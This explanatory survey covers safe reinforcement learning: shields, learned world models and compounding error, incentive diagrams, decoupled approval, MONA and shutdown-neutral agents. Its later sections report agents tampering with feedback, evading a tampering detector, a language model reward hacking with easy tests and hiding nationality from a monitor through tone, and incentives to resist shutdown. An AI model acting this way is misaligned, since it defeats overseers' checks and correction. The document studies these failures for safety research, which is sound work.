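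For camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent networks. The proof requires the true dynamics to be among the plausible models, but an ensemble of a few networks satisfies this only if one of them is exactly right. ActSafe also began by collecting 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. In Safety Gym, after this warm-up, it violated the constraints much less than CPO and two methods designed for images, although one of these earned slightly more reward. In a harder version of one task, with rarer rewards, it still violated the constraint once.

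*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, SOOPER, which avoids the unpenalised warm-up by starting from a cautious policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action whose estimate is 3, but not one whose estimate is 5.

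In SOOPER, the agent learns a bolder policy inside its world model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned, which encourages it to find safe ways of doing better. Like Mentee, SOOPER relies on a trusted policy, but it doesn't leave all exploration to that policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. They assume known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, error margins that hold everywhere and a cautious policy that is safe. In the experiments, they used an ensemble of networks to estimate uncertainty. They found these estimates reliable in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that they are.

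In experiments, SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks where the cautious policy came from an inaccurate simulator, and in a task with camera images. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five training runs while meeting the constraint throughout. The constraint limits average total cost, so the car could meet it and still hit an obstacle. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems.

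*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst plausible model with a finite sample of models and requires the constraints to hold under every one. The paper derives high-probability safety guarantees under regularity conditions and reports safe exploration on a real robot. A practical extension of the method again uses deep ensembles.

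Another approach, conformal prediction, estimates a network's error margins from its errors on held-out data. Given 99 such errors, for example, a margin equal to the 95th smallest will cover a new error from the same source with probability at least 95%, whatever the network's design. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses these margins around a neural world model's predictions to work out which states the system could reach.

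Exploration weakens this guarantee because it takes the agent to states unlike those in the held-out data. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin as new errors are observed. Such methods typically control how often the margin fails over a long run, but even one failure may be unacceptable when mistakes are permanent.

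A theorem can cover a network more directly if most of the network stays fixed. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves that its algorithm always keeps the system within its limits while learning the parameters of a recurrent network's output layer. The proof compares the resulting controller with one that is given the correct parameters, so it assumes that correct parameters exist for the output layer.

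## What is a safety guarantee worth when the transition model is learned?

A separate component called a shield can guarantee safety for any learner, neural or not, by blocking unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. The proof assumes that the shield's model of what each action can lead to is correct. When the model is learned from data, its errors add up from step to step, and an agent that plans with it tends to pick plans whose dangers the model underestimates.

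### Computing a shield from a known model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. The abstraction is a finite description of how the environment may respond to each action. It can leave out probabilities and everything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every safety-relevant response that can really occur.

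One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between a controller, which chooses the actions, and an environment, which may respond in any way the abstraction permits.

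1. Combine the rule and the abstraction into one finite set of game states. The tank has 602.
2. Mark every state in which the rule is broken.
3. Mark every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, permit exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

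At 94 litres the tank is still within its limits, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller is allowed to close it again. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The correctness proof is that the system starts in an unmarked state, at least one permitted action always exists, and every permitted action leads to another unmarked state. The system can therefore break the rule only if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The proof doesn't depend on rewards, Q-values or convergence, so it holds from the first step of training, even for a network with random weights.

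A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. With replacement, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, depending on what the learner records when the shield overrides it, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with deep Q-networks. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without any rescued divers. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as an unshielded one. But while the agent worked from the screen images, the shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state. If the shield had to use another network to read the oxygen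 level from the screen, the guarantee would depend on that network too.

### What the user has to supply

Shielding is well studied in theory but has seen few applications in reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the effort of building models. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects shields to standard training code. The user must still provide

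- a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, with transition probabilities, in a specialised modelling language;
- a safety property, such as never touching lava;
- the highest risk that an action may carry;
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

The library defines an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. In one test, agents had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Shielded agents with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 learned quickly and had few accidents. An unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, a shielded agent with a risk limit of zero learned to avoid an adversary patrolling a fixed route, but the unshielded agent never did.

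Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of an immediate accident and is otherwise harmless. A shield with a 1% limit permits it every time, and an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of an accident.

Pranger and Könighofer generate the models for their grid worlds automatically. For other environments, the user has to write the model. The current method also works only for small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

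The problem grows much faster if the agent can't see which state it is in. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) keeps track of all the states the agent could currently occupy. After each action, the new set contains every state the agent could have reached that fits the latest observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards from every state in the set.

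To guarantee safety with a shield, designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. An extra transition in the model only makes the shield more restrictive, but a missing one can invalidate the guarantee.

A world with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is about 18 billion billion for an 8 × 8 grid. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the world into parts and compute a shield for each. A quadrant of that grid has 65,535 sets, not counting those that include squares just across its border. The local model must cover those squares so that the agent can leave the quadrant safely. Carr and colleagues report that this division keeps agents safe in environments 100 times larger than other leading model-based methods can handle.

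### Estimating the transition probabilities

If engineers can't write down the transition model, they can try each action many times and count the outcomes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using these counts.

The simpler way to learn a transition model treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If a robot has tried a step 100 times without slipping, its estimated chance of slipping is 0. The other way computes an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. For the same 100 attempts and 95% confidence, the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. If the model has 1,000 transitions and all the intervals must contain their true probabilities at once with 95% confidence, the upper end of this interval rises to about 10%.

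The robust shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals. It also limits the total risk with a budget. Suppose the agent may still accept a 5% chance of violating the rule, and its next action leads to one of two states with equal probability. It can then allow 2% in one state and 8% in the other, because the average is 5%. Each state's budget must be at least as large as the risk under the safest policy from that state.

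Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the total probability of a violation within the limit. They tested the shield on three tasks, including a Pacman game, with two versions of each task and 10 to 20,000 samples for every state and action. They trained the policies with PPO.

| Shield | Safety requirement | Reward |
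|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | Often missed with small and moderate samples | Often high |
| Intervals | Met wherever a shield could be built | Low at first, rising with more samples |

With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, as in a slippery version of Pacman. The results are averages over three training runs with 15 evaluation episodes each, too few to reveal rare violations, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof.

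The policy in these experiments can be a neural network, but the model is a table with counts for every state and action. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, a world with 1,000 states and four actions would need 80 million samples. The agent has to collect them before it has a shield, so the researchers used a simulator. Sampling also can't prove that a transition is impossible. The designers must know in advance which transitions exist, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

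### How one-step errors add up

A neural world model doesn't keep counts for each state, and engineers usually know only how well it predicts the next step. Suppose that for every state and action, the predicted distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most ε.

We can see what this implies over H steps by imagining the same policy running in the real world and in the model, with the random outcomes matched as closely as possible.

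1. Both runs start in the same state. As long as they remain together, the policy takes the same action in both.
2. At each step, the runs can be matched so that they separate with probability at most ε.
3. The probability that they separate at some point within H steps is therefore at most Hε.
4. If they never separate, either both violate the safety rule or neither does.

The true and predicted probabilities of a violation therefore differ by at most Hε. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same matching argument to bound the error that a learned model can cause in their shield's estimate of a policy's safety.

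With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the bound Hε is 1, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A tighter bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, or 0.63, and a real system can reach it. Suppose a machine has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, and its model omits the failure. Each one-step prediction is off by only 0.001, but the model predicts a zero probability of failure over 1,000 steps when the true probability is 63%. To bring Hε down to 1% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.00001.

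The bound can use the average error instead of the largest, provided the average is over the states the policy visits in the real world. A low error on old data isn't enough, because a new policy may visit states that data doesn't cover.

A similar result for expected returns is known as the simulation lemma, a name that goes back to work by Kearns and Singh. Let V be the true value of a policy and V̂ its value in the model, with known rewards between 0 and 1. For transition probabilities P and P̂, the difference splits into two parts:

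V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the first part is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second is at most γ times the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. Solving for this largest difference gives

|V − V̂| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the error can be 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly optimal policy by twice as much, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the former and too low for the latter. If the value is the discounted probability of a single accident, it can't exceed 1, and the bound becomes γε/(1 − γ), or about 0.1. This is close to Hε with H = 100, since a discount of 0.99 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

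### Intervening without a model

An overseer can avoid predicting whole trajectories by learning the risk of each action directly. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start from a backup policy that is safe from the initial state. They estimate Q̄(s, a), the discounted probability of an accident if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. The backup policy takes over when the proposed action is riskier than its own choice by more than a threshold η:

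Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η.

With η = 0.01, the rule blocks an action with an estimated risk of 0.05 if the backup policy's risk is 0.02. If the backup policy's risk is 0.9, the rule allows an action whose risk is also 0.9. A rule based on absolute risk would override every action there, even though the backup policy could no longer help.

During training, the learner treats an intervention as the end of the episode and receives a 1-point penalty. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn a policy that rarely triggers the rule and can eventually run without it. In simulated robotics tasks with PPO, the method had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard safe-learning methods.

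The safety theorem doesn't require a table either, but it does require an accurate Q̄. If a learned estimate is within δ of a suitably conservative one for every state and action, the error adds at most

(1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ)

to the bound on the accident probability. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds about 0.2, and an error of 0.005 adds almost 1. Wagener and colleagues thus replace the model's error with the error of a value estimate, which a network can't guarantee in every state.

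### Why planning makes the errors worse

A model may be accurate on average and still be wrong about the plan that an agent selects with it. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, each with a 10% risk of an accident. The model estimates most of these risks correctly, but for each plan it has an independent 5% chance of predicting no risk. The probability that at least one plan looks risk-free is then 99.4%, and it rises as the agent compares more plans. A cautious planner will choose such a plan and face a 10% risk where the model predicted none.

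This doesn't contradict the Hε bound, which holds for every policy if the model's error is at most ε everywhere. But engineers measure ε on data from earlier policies, while the planner favours places where the model is too optimistic, and these may lie outside that data.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration that an agent can exploit errors in a learned model. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, entirely inside a neural model of the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing. When the model had very little randomness, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in it but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Adding randomness made the errors harder to exploit, and the best setting gave averages of 918 steps in the model and 1,092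 in the real game.

The ensembles in ActSafe and SOOPER make such errors harder to exploit where the networks disagree, but a planner can still exploit an error that all the networks share.

### What a world model leaves out

A model can also predict rewards perfectly but lack the information that safety depends on. MuZero, the game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2019, trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not to reconstruct what the agent sees. This works well in board games, where only winning matters. But if a warehouse robot is rewarded only for delivering boxes, breaking a nearby vase doesn't affect its reward, so its model can represent the intact vase and the broken one identically. A safety check that uses this representation can't tell them apart, however much computation it has.

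Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour inside a neural world model, also trains the model to reconstruct images, which encourages it to represent the vase. But this training signal is weak for small objects. A four-pixel object makes up only 0.1% of a 64 × 64 pixel image. SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a predictor of safety costs and a penalty for exceeding a cost limit, and reports almost no costs on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

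A cost predictor has to learn from examples of what it should prevent. ActSafe collected these examples during a warm-up without penalties, while SOOPER started from a cautious policy. Both methods limit only average costs. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, existing shields that use learned dynamics, including those based on learned representations, generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data. A single network that predicts the next state has the same limitation as their shield based on observed frequencies, since neither accounts for errors in its own probabilities. Gaussian-process models provide error margins, but these hold only under assumptions about the real dynamics.

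### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

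A shield for the water tank has the same ingredients on a small scale. In both cases, the AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the certificate concerns its effects. The world model can be inexact and include explicit uncertainty, and the certificate can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a strict proof. AI systems could help write the model, ideally in a form that people can inspect.

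Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Engineers have accurate models of bridges and circuits, but the feared harms often involve biology or human behaviour. For example, nobody can reliably calculate what an unfamiliar DNA sequence would do in a human body. Even a model with perfect laws would need more detailed data about the current state of the world than anyone can collect.

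One reply is that safety requires bounds, not exact predictions. The tank's shield relies on the inflow never exceeding 2 litres per second, and doesn't need the exact inflow at any given moment. But if the bounds are too wide, no shield may exist. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 40 litres per second, three seconds could add 120 litres to a 100-litre tank. A shield could then never open the valve, but the tank might run dry if the valve stayed shut. For an AI system that advises on medicine or politics, bounds wide enough to be correct might rule out almost every useful action.

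Supporters can restrict the method to areas where good models exist. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, named electricity grids as one possible application. Restricting it this way makes the proposal much more plausible, but general-purpose systems get no certificate unless people confine them to such areas.

Another reply is to watch for observations that contradict the model and then switch to a safe fallback. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield can detect such a contradiction, but its safety proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The game used to compute the shield counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield doesn't have to block any action from then on. A fallback would need its own safety argument for a situation that the model excluded, and it would come too late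 if the unexpected event was itself the disaster.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uncertainty about the model itself. Its method weights many theories of the world by how well each explains the data, then judges an action by the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. This yields an upper bound on the true probability of harm under suitable conditions, including that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. A table of a small world can meet this requirement by including every possible transition. For the world at large, a finite neural network can only approximate such a collection of theories, and Bengio and colleagues leave turning their theorems into a working safeguard as an open problem.

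## Do neural learners follow the incentives proved for idealised learners?

Some safety proofs leave out the learning process. They show which variables in a decision problem an optimal policy would gain by controlling or responding to. These proofs seem to hold for both tables and networks, because an optimal policy behaves the same way whatever computes it. But training produces a policy that scored well, which may not be optimal, and parts of the training process that the proofs omit may also have shaped it.

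### Reading an incentive from a graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with a decision node for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into the decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before choosing.

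One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to recommend interesting posts without manipulating the user. Suppose a neutral post leaves the user calm, an inflammatory one makes the user angry, and the click rates are as follows.

| Post | Calm user | Angry user |
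|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The inflammatory post is the optimal choice, earning 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the system showed this post but the user kept the opinions that a neutral post would have produced, the click rate would be 0.4. The other 0.3 comes from changing the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d would change the expected utility through X alone:

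E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is what the agent observes, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else stayed the same. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Even with such a path, some choices of numbers may not create the incentive.

The designers can remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The inflammatory post then earns 0.4 and the neutral one 0.5, so the system chooses the neutral post.

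A response incentive exists for X if every optimal policy changes its decision when X changes in some way. The test for one is to remove the arrows from observations that can't help the agent, then look for a path from X to the decision. Designers may want a response incentive for a shutdown button, but one for race would be a problem in a system that predicts students' grades. Such a system may respond to race without observing it, if race affects which school a student attended and the system observes the school.

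These graphs require designers to know the causal structure, and they don't show how strong an incentive is. An agent may also change a variable as a side effect, without having any incentive to change it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), states that incentives should predict an agent's behaviour, so it limits control incentives to variables the agent can influence.

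Some incentive results predict a trained agent's behaviour better than others. A missing control path supports the stronger prediction, because no policy, optimal or not, can then raise the utility in the diagram through X. The absence of a response incentive means only that some optimal policy ignores X, so a trained policy may still respond to it. Both results concern the utility in the diagram, but training may select policies for something else.

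### Myopic learners inside an outer loop

Setting the discount factor to zero should remove any incentive for an agent to influence the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether it does, using a game in which the agent cooperates or defects at each step. The agent's reward depends on both its current action and its previous one, but it can't observe the previous one.

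| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next reward by 1. A learner with a discount factor of zero values only the current reward, so it should defect. REINFORCE agents with a single adjustable parameter almost always defected.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that has been cooperating earns 0 on the last step of an interval, and one that has been defecting earns −0.5. Population-based training compares agents by this reward, so it tends to copy the cooperators. Selection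 therefore credits actions with later rewards, which the individual learners never do.

To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when intervals were longer than one step. Population-based training produced some cooperation even with one-step intervals. They attribute this to the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous action.

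That correlation can mislead a table learner without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount of zero, an exploration rate of 0.1 and one stored average for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. The rewards in the game explain how this can last:

1. While the agent prefers to cooperate, it cooperates 95% of the time. Cooperating earns −0.05 on average, and an occasional defection earns 0.45.
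2. These defections eventually raise the estimate for defecting above the one for cooperating, and the agent switches.
3. After its first defection, each further one earns −0.5. The estimate for defecting soon falls again, and the agent returns to cooperating.

The agents learned to cooperate only from a specially chosen start, with one artificial memory of a bad defection and the previous action set to "cooperate". Without this start, they always learned to defect. The result is consistent with the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which assumes the learner observes the full state. It shows that a tabular learner with a discount factor of zero isn't guaranteed to behave myopically when part of the state is hidden.

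Krueger and colleagues also tested a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units that recommended articles on a simulated news site. Each recommendation changed the user's interests and how likely similar users were to return. With population-based training as the outer loop, the network's predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows how an outer loop can amplify them but doesn't measure how large they are on real sites.

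The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the game, this lowered cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes on the news site, where the copies grew different from one another and the best recommendations for one may not have suited another.

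An influence diagram of the inner learner alone would leave out all of this. To predict the trained agent's behaviour, the diagram must include every process that selects among agents. An engineer who trains several myopic models and keeps the one with the best long-term results is also selecting among agents, though the effect is probably weaker than that of repeated automatic selection.

### Scoring one action while taking another

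An agent that can alter its own feedback has an incentive to do so. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a supervisor who scores each action according to its overall consequences. Because these scores already account for the future, the agent can learn with a discount factor of zero, maximising only its current score. This removes its incentive to create opportunities for later tampering, but it still gains by tampering now.

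Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 points to any score. The agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. If the agent presses the button half the time, a query about working receives 6 points on average and a query about pressing receives 5. The button raises both averages by 5, so working still scores higher.

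The proof for policy gradients takes one line. Let k be the query, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval and c the amount that the executed action adds. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because the query and the executed action are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Tampering therefore does not change the average update.

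This equation holds for any policy with adjustable probabilities, whether it is a table or a neural network. But it covers only the average update in a given state, not the policy that learning ends with. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers approval, but only for a simple policy that mixes two fixed ones. They can't prove convergence to the best policy for ordinary networks. Their Q-learning version has a convergence proof only for a table. This version also gives more weight to queries that the agent rarely makes.

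The theory assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the query. An assistant that persuaded its supervisor to approve of persuasion would break this assumption, because it would raise the score of persuasion in particular. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real situations.

The method was tested with deep networks in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

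| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often they move by accident. The decoupled policy gradient method matched this rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as much, and its rate rose to 19% without the extra weight for rare queries. Uesato and colleagues suggest that function approximation may make this weighting less effective, but they don't rule out other explanations.

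Most of the averages come from only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform with a human supervisor who makes mistakes.

Learning from approval with a discount of zero already prevented much of the tampering. These agents mostly gathered apples, but they moved a block when they came across one. This is what the theory predicts for a myopic agent without decoupling.

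Uesato and colleagues also tried using a trained detector to penalise tampering. When tested on a separate agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But the penalty left an incentive to find tampering that the detector missed, and an agent trained with it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### MONA and language models

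A reward hack is a way of earning high reward that the designers wouldn't want. Some hacks need several steps, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent these multi-step hacks with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only those whose individual steps the overseer expects to be useful.

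The MONA theorem uses an influence diagram to show that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Unlike an ordinary agent, it has none on later states or rewards, because no path leads from them to its objective. Since the incentive on approval remains, MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

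The theorem treats each action as a separate decision, but a language model uses the same weights for every step. An update that improves the second step can also change what the model does in the first. The diagram doesn't rule out a hack that arises this way, so whether the result applies to such a model is partly an empirical question.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each task, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

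- In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the program earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.
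- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model avoided mentioning nationality, which a monitor penalised, but described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model's performance hardly changed.

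These results held across ten training runs per method in the coding task and five in the loan task. But the researchers designed both tasks to contain a two-step hack that increases reward. In the coding task, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training, and they believe this affected what it explored.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its text. This scoring method adds a path to the diagram from the text through the loan decision to the agent's objective, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, even though the agent still optimises only one step.

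MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, the model could have written a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA may also prevent agents from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first thought was a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

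### Making an agent indifferent to how long it runs

Another proposal changes the goal so that the agent has no preference about when it shuts down. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the theorem behind this proposal, which Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the prospects of staying on will reliably act to prevent shutdown whenever it can influence its probability. One assumption is that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button.

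Thornley's solution is to remove the preference. The agent may prefer one episode to another only if both have the same length. To train this, Cullen and colleagues use a reward that discourages the agent from always choosing the same length, so it learns to choose among lengths at random. They score the resulting policies by two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ_l P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ_l P(l) · E[C | l] / E*[C | l]

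Here P(l) is the probability of an episode of length l, C is the number of coins collected, and E* is the expected number under the best policy for that length.

Suppose an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The agent can collect at most one coin in the short episode and two in the long one. An agent that presses the button in half of its episodes has a neutrality of 1, the maximum. Pressing it in nine episodes out of ten gives 0.47, and always pressing it gives 0. Usefulness is 1 in all three cases if the agent collects every coin it can in the time available.

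A neutral agent therefore still delays shutdown half the time but shows no preference for doing so. Researchers can measure this directly in a trained agent instead of inferring it from a theorem about optimal policies. Cullen and colleagues' deep agents scored highly, which is evidence that a network can learn this behaviour, but collecting coins in a grid is a limited test of how an agent would treat a real off-switch.

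Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much reward. In the example, an ordinary agent would always press the button and collect two coins, while a neutral one would average 1.5. If the long episode offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. How much the loss matters depends on why the episode would end. If operators want to stop the agent, its willingness to give up coins is the purpose of the training. If staying on only requires routine maintenance, the agent loses reward for no benefit.

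Thorstad also argues that an agent may accept shutdown without being neutral. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences could have good reason to comply. This argument works only if training produces an agent that cares about those preferences, which Thornley's assumptions neither guarantee nor rule out.

### Does a trained agent seek reward?

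Incentive proofs work out what would maximise the training objective. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alexander Turner questions whether this tells us what a trained agent will pursue. In a policy gradient method, the reward scales an update that strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action. The network needn't represent reward or aim for it. REINFORCE could learn to move down in the five-square world without any internal estimate of how much reward the goal gives. A strategy the agent never tries doesn't affect its weights, however much reward the strategy would earn.

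A mistake in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment supports this last point. In one run, they reversed the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned reward instead of a penalty. A model that maximised reward would have mentioned it, but the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed nationality through tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this limited what it explored.

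But neural learners trained on flawed rewards did behave in ways that an incentive analysis would predict. The loan model found a hidden way to use nationality, the coding model wrote easy tests, and the apple-gathering agent evaded its detector. These results are evidence that reward incentives matter for neural learners.

These results don't show that the models wanted reward. The coding model may have learned to seek a high score, or it may have learned a habit of writing easy tests because those tests preceded high scores. Both explanations fit its behaviour in training. To distinguish them, researchers could tell the model that a different set of tests would determine its reward. A model that sought reward should then change its approach, while one with a habit might keep writing easy tests.

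Krueger and colleagues' cooperating agents show that a learner can follow an incentive without representing it. Each agent's policy had only one parameter, which set the probability of defecting, so it could not represent reward. Selection alone made the agents act as if they valued future reward. An incentive analysis can therefore predict behaviour without describing the agent's goals, as long as the selection pressure and the situation stay the same.

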